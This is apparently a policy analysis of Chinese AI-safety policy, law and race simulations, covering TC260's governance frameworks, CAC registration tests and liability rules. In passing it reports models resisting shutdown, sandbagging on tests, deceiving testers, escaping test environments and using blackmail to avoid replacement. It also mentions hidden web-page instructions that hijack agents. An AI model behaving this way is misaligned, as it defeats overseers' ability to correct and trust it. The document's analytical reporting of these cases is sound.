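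The experiment tests individual incentives, with a few pounds at stake and no risk of a disaster that would harm both players. It also has no government, whereas a Chinese developer would answer to one that could forbid or require the Unsafe choice. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend that policymakers reduce competitive pressure, but their experiment did not vary that pressure, since every player had one rival and the same prize.

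### Intelligence Rising

Governments take part in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher et al. (2025) describe what the game's facilitators learned from running 43 games over four years. The players came mainly from the United States and Europe.

The game usually has four teams, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Two play the American and Chinese governments, and the others play companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent or Baidu. Each turn covers two years. The teams negotiate and then choose public and secret actions, such as recruiting researchers, hacking a rival, signing a treaty or paying for safety research. Dice rolls determine whether uncertain actions succeed.

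The teams are working towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys such a system rolls dice to determine whether it is safe, usually even after a long international effort to make it safe. More than one team often reaches this stage on the final turn. Each team then rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad outcome, so even a careful Chinese team that makes no mistakes can lose because of another team's accident.

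Gruetzemacher et al. report that people playing the Chinese government tend to prioritize safe AI. In games that China "wins", the teams have often reduced the safety risks as far as they can. Players portray China as at least as diligent about safety as the United States, and more predictable. They portray companies as less responsible than either government, especially near the end of a game, when companies that have warned governments for years about the dangers of AI cut corners to finish first.

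The facilitators attribute much of China's success to its control over companies. The Chinese government and company teams often sit at the same table and plan their moves together without being told to. Chinese companies seldom break promises to their government in secret, while American companies do so much more often. Chinese teams can also nationalise a company more easily, which ends some of the domestic competition that would push developers to hurry.

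Some of these advantages come from the game's rules. When the American team tries to nationalise a company, facilitators make it pass extra checks that represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. The American team also faces an election every four years, and a change of president often undoes its earlier agreements. These assumptions are reasonable, but they make it easier for China to act consistently, so the game can't provide independent evidence that the real Chinese state would coordinate its companies better.

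The players' choices are also weak evidence about China. Gruetzemacher et al. say that many players are much more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones, and that even Americans struggle to switch between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one. Someone who has read that the Communist Party values control may play a cautious Chinese leader for that reason. The game then doesn't test the optimistic argument about China, because the player has already assumed it. Chinese officials and engineers playing their own institutions would provide better evidence, though they might present their country as more careful than it is.

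The paper also reports patterns that the facilitators remember and agree on, mostly without counts. It does not say how many games China won or compare the safety rolls in those games with the rolls in American victories. It does say, without exception, that no team ever delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of an imminent safety concern, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. The Chinese teams took their extra care only in earlier steps, such as paying for safety research and talking to American companies about safety.

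### What the losing side does

The side that is behind causes many of the worst endings in Intelligence Rising. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacks the leader to stop it from deploying its AI, usually by hacking and sometimes with military force. Gruetzemacher et al. have often seen a losing country start a conflict that undid strong safety work. War makes an accident more likely in the game because it destroys safety research and gives everyone a reason to deploy quickly.

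In some games China attacks, particularly when two American companies are racing each other and neglecting safety. If China led, the United States would have the motive to attack. The formal models also treat a desperate follower as a danger, but because it deploys its own risky AI. In the games, the follower might also use force against a careful leader.

Agreements between the two countries seldom solve this problem. Few games produce a deal to slow down or develop the technology jointly. When one does, the facilitator asks each party in secret whether it will comply, and usually at least one party with a strong research programme decides to cheat.

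The facilitators live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as committed to Western values, but over the years they have become more willing to accept a Chinese victory. They would want an agreement that protected the independence of Western countries, and they consider such an outcome far better than a global catastrophe. Their change of mind is interesting because it goes against their political preferences, but it is based on the same games and mostly Western players.

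RAND, an American research organisation, has used a series of exercises to look more closely at how the US government might react. The players act as senior members of the National Security Council. According to RAND, they receive a crisis scenario, discuss options prepared by their staff and recommend a response to the president. In one scenario, Two Moonshots, a major Chinese programme is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and an American company asks the government for help.

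RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that players in that scenario debated how China could endanger American security if it reached AGI first, and had to judge whether claims about the Chinese programme's timetable were believable. They often recommended more investment and looser energy regulations, and discussed giving AI companies access to sensitive or classified data. These responses fit the race models, which predict that in a close contest, fear of a Chinese lead makes the other side speed up, whether or not the fear is well founded. Since everyone plays an American official, the exercise provides no evidence about how careful the Chinese programme would be.

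The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates Gan used, runs its own simulation game. In one version, China is unusually cautious and competent, and its government considers both an AI takeover and American dominance unacceptable. The American companies behave roughly as the players expect them to in reality, and one player controls the AI systems, whose goals may be harmful. The game begins about nine months before AI greatly surpasses human abilities.

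One player reported that the AI systems easily won a simulation game in which China put its effort into safety and into catching up in computing power. China had nothing to offer the American side, which was ahead and refused to slow down. The same player had seen the humans win easily in an earlier game, in which a cautious American government led an international pause. China made a counterproposal in that game, but even economic partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing the United States to support it.

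These were single games, and one participant thought the Chinese side could have pushed harder for an early deal. Still, the difference between them suggests that a government's caution does more good when its country is ahead. Neither game gave the lead to a cautious China, the situation optimists about a Chinese lead have in mind.

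## How much weight Chinese policy statements give to AI accidents

The cautious Chinese government in these games was a role that players had chosen or been assigned. Evidence about the real government starts with the many statements Chinese officials have made and published about AI risk, which differ greatly in authority. Officials throughout the country have to study a warning from Xi Jinping, but most will never see the same warning from a researcher at a ministry's think tank.

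### Which statements carry authority

| Kind of statement | Who issues it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech | Xi Jinping | Tells the whole party and government what matters |
| Plenum decision | The party's Central Committee, which meets about once a year | Sets the party's agenda for several years |
| State Council plan | The Chinese cabinet | Gives tasks to ministries and local governments |
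| Ministry rule | The CAC, MIIT and similar bodies | Binds companies, usually with penalties |
| Standards body's guidance | TC260 | Advises companies and may lead to formal standards |
| Think-tank report | CAICT and others | Informs officials |

This order reflects political authority, not legal force. A speech by Xi creates no legal duty for developers, while a CAC rule, which ranks far lower, can keep a product off the market. Even a law can be mainly a signal. *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, takes this view of the AI provision in the revised Cybersecurity Law, which gives developers no new obligations.

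A statement from the bottom of the table can easily be mistaken for government policy. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises an essay by Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who proposes that the State Council should have the legal power to suspend work on AI systems that threaten human survival. Zhou works for a state institution, but he was trying to persuade the government and had no authority to speak for it. He also acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

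Low-ranking statements can still show where policy may go next, because experts often raise a risk before leaders do. In November 2025 an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, called for international emergency procedures that could suspend risky experiments. But the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety. Concordia AI concluded that experts were still leading discussion of the most serious risks, with little involvement from top leaders.

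### From the 2024 plenum to Xi's 2026 speech

In July 2024 the Central Committee's third plenum passed a long resolution on reform that called for a system to supervise AI safety and linked the subject to national security. A researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank close to the security services, therefore expected AI safety to be a key area of work for the next five years. The researcher's essay, summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), lists slower development than other countries among AI's risks to national security. By that definition, a Chinese lead would improve AI safety even if it made accidents more likely.

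In February 2025 China replaced its 2005 National Emergency Response Plan with a revised version that added AI safety to a list of risks to monitor, along with animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days later the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials, held a study session on public security, where it grouped AI with natural disasters, workplace accidents, unsafe food and drugs, and cybersecurity, and called for preventing harm from these risks.

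Most of these hazards are unintended, so the two lists are better evidence of concern about accidents than the word *anquan* alone would be. But officials cannot tell from a list alone what an AI emergency would look like, and TC260 published guidelines for classifying such incidents only in September 2025.

The Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025. The official summary focused on advanced chips, basic software and research, but Xi also called for technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. At a January 2026 session on future technologies in general, he warned about loss of control. Outsiders see only summaries of these sessions, as Rebecca Arcesati notes in DigiChina's *Forum*. Xi's public speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 contains his first known reference to loss of control as a risk of AI specifically.

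The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) quotes a speech in which Xi demanded that AI "always remain under human control". He also distinguished between inherent risks, which come from faults in the technology, and secondary risks, which come from its effects on society. Arcesati thinks this distinction may mean he worries about how developers design models. She is less sure that Chinese leaders share AI researchers' concern about alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. The day before the speech, the party's main theoretical journal published an essay with a broader idea of human control, which includes people keeping their own judgement and power as they come to rely on AI.

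Xi had changed his description of the danger more than the remedies he proposed. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research consultancy, writes in the same forum that he called for new laws, emergency response and systems to monitor technical risks. He had asked for all three in April 2025.

### Growth in the same policies

The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025, the main policy for spreading AI through the economy, aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. According to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, the plan also calls for stronger safety capabilities and more agile governance. The plan sets no numerical target for either. The party's October 2025 proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan had a similar balance, calling for AI Plus across the economy and adding a shorter passage on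 governing AI through laws, rules and ethical standards.

Officials also emphasise different things to different audiences. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called unrestrained competition in AI a "gray rhino", a term for a likely danger that people neglect. Concordia AI takes the phrase seriously because Chinese officials rarely use it about specific risks, and when they used it about finance, concrete action tended to follow. Six weeks after Ding's speech, the government's annual work report to the Chinese legislature added references to large models and AI-powered robots but did not address AI safety. The state planning agency's own report did mention integrating safety and ethics into AI research and applications.

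Ding also compared safety to a car's brakes, which a driver must be able to rely on to accelerate with confidence. The comparison presents growth and safety as goals that support each other, but it doesn't show which one leaders would give up when a precaution slows development. Sheehan and Singer (2025), two Carnegie Endowment analysts, judged in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that China was giving more weight to development than to risk, in both rhetoric and practice. They also thought that the growing technical detail in Chinese guidance might be turning symbolic language about safety into something more serious.

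### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

Most of that detail is in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the committee has published every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. Each version lists AI risks and suggests ways to reduce them.

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future risk: AI could gather resources, copy itself and try to seize power | The same danger after a sudden leap in intelligence | Also a present fault: some models resist shutdown, deceive testers and break out of test environments |
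| Weapons | AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Terrorists could get weapons knowledge from AI systems | A separate category for cyberattacks, including attacks that an AI agent starts by itself |
| Open-weight models | Flaws in a model pass to others built on it | Flaws spread, and criminals can train malicious models | Users can remove safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |
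| Countermeasures | Exclude weapons data from training, trace end use, register the most powerful systems | Circuit breakers, "one-click control", final decisions by humans, risk grading | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response, supervised trials, a risk framework for agents |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists loss of control last among 26 risks, in a group of ethical problems that also includes discrimination and disruption of the social order. TC260 proposed two technical measures for this group, which are that developers filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, and that systems in key sectors have emergency controls. Neither deals directly with an AI system that copies itself or seeks power. The suggestion to register systems above a certain level of computing power comes closer, but the framework does not specify that level.

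Version 2.0 added a principle of preventing loss of control, which an expert commentary on the CAC's website linked to threats to human survival. TC260 also proposed the first countermeasures against loss of control, including circuit breakers for extreme situations. The official English text also uses "loss of control" when discussing weapons, but there the phrase means dangerous knowledge reaching terrorists, which is misuse rather than an accident.

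Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. They found its remedy unsatisfying, since it only called for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another.

The biggest change came in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which no longer treats loss of control only as a prediction. Its section on model faults now covers unauthorised access to computer systems, deception of testers and refusal to follow instructions. A box cites industry reports of models that disabled scripts meant to shut them down, performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, or escaped their test environment to improve their score and broke into real systems outside.

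These count as accidents here because nobody wanted the model to do them. A new entry on cyberattacks describes another such accident, in which an agent pursuing a legitimate task breaks the rules and attacks another system without any human instruction. TC260 says such an attack could cause a large security incident without warning. In the preface, TC260 also raises recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, and questions whether people will be able to foresee and control where it leads.

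Version 3.0 explains specifically why a fault in an open-weight model is hard to correct after release. But it does not treat closed models as the safe alternative, since outsiders can't easily check their developers' safeguards.

The countermeasures are less developed. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technical support centre, told state media that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and weak safeguards. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes him and reports plans to combine companies' self-assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. His list omits tests for deception or resistance to shutdown, although these are among the main additions to the framework.

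The framework also covers much more than accidents. Versions 1.0 and 3.0 count foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. Both versions also make AI innovation a priority, and version 3.0 calls it the first priority.

None of the three versions is binding. In an interview on state broadcaster CCTV's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law compared version 3.0 to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the annual updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without issuing new binding law.

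Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into standards faster than the United States would. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan for 24 current and future standards. By October 2025 it had completed some standards on labelling AI-generated content, which help readers recognise fakes but do little to stop a model from escaping control. The plan also included a guide to building safeguards against loss of control, but in early 2025 Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing it.

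### Competing priorities

CAICT has published the clearest official ranking of AI risks, in a November 2025 report. According to Concordia AI's summary, CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in some industries, because they are common but not very severe. It gave medium-to-low priority to loss of control of human-level AI, which it considered potentially very severe but unlikely in the near future. For this risk, CAICT recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

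The low ranking of loss of control is only a weak sign of indifference. If the method gives likelihood and maturity as much weight as severity, any distant catastrophe will rank below a common nuisance. Loss of control should also move up the ranking as evidence accumulates, and much of the evidence in version 3.0 is about things that models have already done. A new ranking that still put it near the bottom would be a stronger sign of indifference.

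CAICT's researchers cite such evidence in their January 2026 report, including an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of trials to avoid being replaced. But they also describe a worldwide shift of attention from broad risks to practical problems in industry, and CAICT's own tests have moved in that direction. In April 2024 its safety benchmark covered models' desire for power and hostility to humanity, but ChinAI, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, reports that an update in May 2025 gave results only for hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

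CAICT belongs to MIIT, which promotes industry, so its priorities may differ from those of the CAC or the party leadership, and it has less authority than any of the three. The ranking shows that one influential group of specialists did not consider loss of control urgent in late 2025, but Xi's warnings in 2026 came later and count for more.

A more basic objection is that Chinese "safety" policy puts political control first. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, bases this argument on a CAC safety standard that took effect in November 2025. The standard covers 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values", and requires developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions. One set of sample questions treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Alex Colville, a researcher at the group, warns Western readers not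 to assume that Chinese officials share their understanding of AI safety.

Colville criticises Sheehan and Singer's optimism, but all three agree that control of political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. They disagree about whether the newer concern with accidents will also produce such rules. Colville's evidence is strong on what regulators have enforced so far but weaker on how they would treat a dangerous system, because the standard covers public services that generate content, where political speech was always likely to be the main concern.

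The party's desire to keep political control may help prevent accidents in which humans lose control of an AI. Sheehan and Singer point out that such an AI would also escape the party's control. The party therefore has a reason to prevent these accidents even if it cares little about alignment research. It has less reason to prevent accidents that don't threaten its authority, such as an agent destroying a hospital's records.

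### Would a lead make Chinese leaders more cautious?

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, suggests in DigiChina's *Forum* that concern has grown because Chinese models have improved. She writes that when the models were far behind, Chinese decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant, low-priority problem and thought it was enough to regulate how companies used them. As the models have approached the frontier, leaders have moved safety up from the bottom of their speeches. Xi also gave it more attention than usual at a national science and technology conference a few days before his Shanghai speech.

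If Lu is right, overtaking the United States should make Chinese leaders even more cautious. The timing fits reasonably well, because Xi began to talk about loss of control as the gap in hacking ability narrowed. But concern began earlier, since the plenum resolution and version 1.0 of the framework both date from 2024, when Chinese models were well behind.

Officials may instead be reacting to how powerful AI has become, whichever country builds it. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* links Anthropic's Mythos, an American model, to the return of AI safety to US-China talks in May 2026. In September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger Chinese infrastructure. He was concerned partly because China was behind, so a Chinese lead would reduce that concern. But concern about accidents might grow, because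 the most capable systems would then be in Chinese data centres.

Diplomacy could also explain the change. Lu notes that Chinese leaders now have more reason to show foreign governments and customers that they share their concerns, and she leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. Shortly before President Trump's visit in May 2026, the official People's Daily called AI safety a shared challenge for China and the United States, according to Concordia AI. Past behaviour gives some reason for doubt. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) quotes an analyst saying that Beijing used earlier safety talks with the Biden administration mainly to gather information, and often sent diplomats without technical expertise.

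Diplomacy can't explain all of these statements. The National Emergency Response Plan and the Politburo session on public security were for Chinese officials. Sheehan and Singer think version 2.0 of the framework was also meant mainly for a domestic audience, partly because TC260 released it during a national cybersecurity week instead of waiting a week for the United Nations General Assembly. Xi's conference speech is harder to classify because he was addressing both domestic and foreign audiences.

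Arcesati suggests that reported plans to restrict foreign access to Chinese open-weight models could come from concern about alignment or from fear that valuable technology will leak abroad. Leading developers have more to lose from leaks, so a Chinese lead would probably strengthen that fear. Fewer open-weight releases would leave fewer copies that nobody can recall or repair, but more secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to notice a dangerous model. Xi again supported open-source AI in his Shanghai speech, which Schaefer takes as a sign that China is not ready to give up the influence it brings.

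In a later commentary, Schaefer attributes China's tighter regulation and willingness to slow model releases to its long-term strategy. In her view, China sees AI as a decade-long contest over who supplies the developing world, sets international rules and makes the best economic use of the technology. A government that thinks this way can accept delays, so its caution would not depend on having a lead. It might become less patient if it came to believe a few months' advantage could decide the contest.

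The evidence supports Lu's description of what has changed better than her explanation of why. Chinese leaders talk about AI accidents more often and more specifically than they did in 2024, and would probably keep doing so if a Chinese company took the lead. It is much less certain that the lead itself would make them more cautious. Lu adds that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models.

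Until the autumn of 2026, Chinese developers were catching up with the frontier while AI was becoming more powerful, which made these explanations hard to separate. The developers' slower progress that autumn may help. If Chinese models fall further behind and official warnings about loss of control keep growing, closeness to the frontier was probably not the main cause of the warnings.

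## What Chinese law requires before and after a model is released

Xi's speeches and TC260's framework warn about AI accidents but place no legal duties on developers. Developers' legal duties come from other texts and depend on what they do with their models. Suppose a company in Beijing trains the world's most capable model, uses it for several months in its own research, launches it as a public chatbot and then publishes its weights. Chinese law is strictest at the public launch. It barely regulates the months of internal use before that, although a model could already escape human control during this period.

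### Training and internal use

The company needs no licence to start training. The main binding rules for a model like this are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in 2023. They require lawful training data and respect for copyright and personal information, but these duties do not depend on the model's capability. The Measures also exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover internal deployment, however long it lasts.

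Some of China's most influential AI lawyers think this approach has helped the industry. In a *Science* article summarised by Concordia AI, they and their co-authors write that Chinese rules encourage innovation by focusing on companies that provide services and exempting research and open-source release. The group includes the lead drafters of two unofficial AI laws and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek. But they also suggest more caution with frontier models, because criminals could misuse an open one to cause extreme harm.

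One newer set of rules, on ethics review, does apply before launch. MIIT and nine other institutions issued it in April 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees that review AI projects before they go ahead, and some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. An earlier draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that phrase.

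The ethics review is a weak check on accidents because the committee belongs to the organisation whose project it reviews. An organisation can hire an outside service centre instead, though the same centre may not do both reviews of a project. The first review also comes before the project starts, when nobody knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do. How well the review works depends heavily on the detailed risk-assessment standards, which CAICT and another state institute were still planning when the measures came out.

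No Chinese rule requires a developer to stop training, or to add safeguards, when a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues propose one in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026). They want regulators to require regular tests for catastrophic risks and to require every frontier developer to maintain a frontier safety policy. In their view, current Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and security breaches, not catastrophes.

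The United States has no federal law of this kind either, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of such risks from using their models internally. Unlike the CAC, California's officials don't approve models before launch.

### Registration with the CAC

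Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires registration for any public service that can shape opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general-purpose chatbots. The company must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, complies with fair business practices, respects individual rights and is adequately transparent and reliable.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these principles into tests. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory, but regulators use it to judge applications. The developer runs the tests itself or hires another company to run them, then sends the results to the CAC's provincial office. Officials there test the model with their own questions before the national CAC makes the final decision. An app that uses somebody else's registered model goes through a simpler local procedure.

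The scoring rules go back to a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024.

| What the test measures | Minimum number of questions | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000, covering all 31 risks | At least 90% of sampled answers |
| Whether the model refuses forbidden questions | 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it still answers harmless questions | 500 | No more than 5% refused |

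The third test stops a developer from passing the second with a model that refuses everything. It covers subjects such as Chinese politics and history, which a nervous developer might otherwise block entirely.

The 31 risks fall into five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting people to overthrow the state |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by sex or age |
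| Commercial violations | 5 | Revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of individual rights | 7 | Exposing personal information |
| Unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | Seriously wrong medical information |

Only the last group is mainly about accidents. One of the seven risks to individual rights, harm to a person's physical or mental health, also covers some accidents. So three of the 31 risks cover accidents, and none of those three is loss of control.

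These few risks also count for little in the score. The 2024 document requires at least 50 questions on each risk in the first two groups and 20 on each of the others. A developer could therefore use only 40 of 2,000 questions to test the two reliability risks. A model that got all 40 wrong and everything else right would score 98 percent, well above the pass mark.

The tests are also limited by their question-and-answer format, which can show whether a model will insult a minority or explain how to make a bomb, but not what it would do with access to a company's computers. To find that out, testers have to give the model tools and a task, then watch whether it breaks rules to finish the job. This is harder with models that behave differently when they detect a test.

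Registration has nevertheless given the state a working system of control. The CAC counted about 300 registered services by the end of 2024 and about 600 by November 2025, so the total for late 2026 is probably well above 600. The CAC can demand information about a service's training data and algorithms, and can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation. It could add tests for deception or resistance to shutdown by changing the standard, without a new law. Zhang and colleagues take the numerical pass marks as evidence that Chinese regulators are willing to set firm technical requirements.

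If a Chinese developer led in AI, registration would work like the legal minimum for safety in the race models, because every Chinese competitor must register too. But registration mainly guarantees that a model's political and social content is acceptable.

### Newer tests for dangerous behaviour

Two state institutes have been developing broader tests. CAICT, which had narrowed its published safety results in 2025, released a second version of its benchmark in February 2026. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, this version adds a section on frontier risks that includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. It also has new sections on AI agents and on industries such as energy, finance and transport.

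CAICT has been slower to use the new tests than to announce them. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark. Its first results for the year covered agents that run on users' own devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. CAICT usually publishes results without naming the models, so a regulator could learn that a problem exists, but customers couldn't tell which model to avoid.

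A different institute under MIIT began building its own benchmark in July 2026. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The institute plans to combine automated stress tests with human oversight, and to examine 31 risks in five categories. Those numbers match GB/T 45654-2025, so the benchmark may reuse the standard's list. If so, it would measure the same risks more thoroughly but still omit loss of control.

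### Agents and companions

In early 2026 OpenClaw, a free AI agent that people install on their own computers or on cloud servers, spread quickly in China. On 5 February MIIT warned through its vulnerability database of security risks in some versions. In mid-March CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, added warnings about malicious plug-ins and about hidden instructions on web pages that trick the agent into leaking data. It also warned that OpenClaw could misunderstand what its user wanted, which is a risk of accidents rather than misuse. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", since "lobster farming" is a nickname for running the agent.

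These agencies reacted within weeks, and the ministry's manual drew more than a million views on one social network. But the warnings left the decision to users, and nothing in this episode forced OpenClaw's developers to change the software.

TC260 followed with a draft guide to installing, configuring and removing OpenClaw safely, and then a 90-page report on agents in general. The report identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one or two years. According to AI Safety in China, the report concentrates on near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. It also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, both of which would help prevent loss of control. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that TC260's practice guides are not binding. A formal standard for agents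 could matter much more if the CAC started using it in registration.

The rules on AI companions, services that keep up an emotional relationship with a user, are binding on companies. The CAC and four other agencies issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They ban virtual partners and virtual family members for minors, and require parental consent for users under 14. They also address a serious unintended harm, a companion's failure to help a user who is thinking about suicide. The draft of December 2025 would have required a human to take over such a conversation. The final version requires companies only to take "necessary intervention measures" and to contact a guardian or emergency contact.

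The human takeover would have been expensive for a service with millions of users, and Concordia AI had expected officials to drop requirements that industry could not meet at scale. The same revision made the protections for children stricter. Chinese regulators can therefore write binding rules on unintended harm in a few months when they care about the victims, but they also drop costly precautions. A rule that required a human to supervise powerful agents would probably meet the same objection.

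### Publishing the weights and exporting the model

After launch, the company in the example wants to publish its model's weights. The Interim Measures regulate public services, so publishing weights does not in itself require registration. Most large developers also run a chatbot on the same model and must register it, but the tests cover that service, not the altered versions others may build from the weights.

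Export law could add a check. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of China's catalogue of controlled technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports 40 additions, 23 of which concern AI. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26, which companies could export only after meeting certain conditions. Until the final version appears, companies must register specified exports in advance, which is separate from registering with the CAC.

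Size alone can bring a large model under the draft. Training compute of 10^26 operations is enough, and so are 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The two figures can give different answers for the same model. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters that a model uses at one time by the number of word fragments in its training data, and then by six:

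training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × word fragments

Many Chinese models use only a small part of their parameters for each word. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion at a time and learns from 40 trillion word fragments. Its training takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, an eighth of the compute threshold, but the draft would still cover it because of its parameter count.

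California's SB 53 also uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, and it requires large developers of such models to explain how they manage catastrophic risk. Under the Chinese draft, exceeding that threshold affects whether the technology may go abroad, but the model can remain in full use inside China.

The stated aims are mostly to protect technology. Analysts quoted by Global Times want to prevent the outflow of core technologies, and China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) gives a similar account from officials and experts. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry calls the revision routine management of the technology trade and says it targets no particular country. The prohibited items include the core technology of models trained on sensitive national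 data, and of agents that serve national defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. Banning these exports protects secrets but does not make the agents more reliable.

The draft partly addresses safety. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit the export of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering software flaws. These provisions apply according to what a system can do, regardless of its size. The ministry also lists preventing misuse among its aims. But the provisions deal with hacking by foreign users, and a Chinese company could still run the same system at home, where it might attack a computer without anyone intending it.

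The exceptions weaken the controls further. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would not apply to foreign customers who use a restricted model through a developer's own online connection. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get a simpler licence. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced on 22 October, six days after the draft appeared, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for open release and overseas licensing. Six days is very little time to test a model for dangerous abilities, so officials probably relied on paperwork or earlier tests.

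The controls would therefore mainly protect technology, at least at first. They could still reduce accident risk as a side effect, by keeping more models where their developers can repair them or switch them off. The licence would also give officials a chance to demand safety tests before an open-weight model is released, which Chinese law does not otherwise provide.

Two scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, propose a permanent centre for assessing the risks of open-source AI, in a paper summarised by *AI Safety in China*. The centre would sort models into three tiers by their capability and by how easily they could spread. They don't think open models urgently need regulation yet, but they warn that a jump in capability could change this quickly. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* cites signs that the government may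 adopt some kind of tiered system.

### Who pays after an accident

If the model causes harm despite all this, victims can sue. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court (2026) told lower courts how to decide disputes about AI in its *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*. Unless another law provides otherwise, a developer is liable only if it was at fault. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, how serious the risks were, what precautions the developer took and what else was technically possible. They should also consider how far the user could foresee and control the harm.

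Physical products follow a stricter rule. Sun Haoliang of Northwest University of Political Science and Law explains in Legal Daily's *规则转译* (2026) that a self-driving car falls under product liability, which depends on whether the product was defective. The car's ability to learn by itself and the user's degree of control are factors in deciding that. Generative AI falls under the fault rule because it mainly produces digital information and does not directly injure anyone.

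An agent that wiped a hospital's records would be hard to place in this division, because it is software but its mistakes could injure patients. The fault rule would require the hospital to show that the developer had neglected a reasonable precaution, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. Under the opinion, judges are to use expert assessors and technical investigators, which may help.

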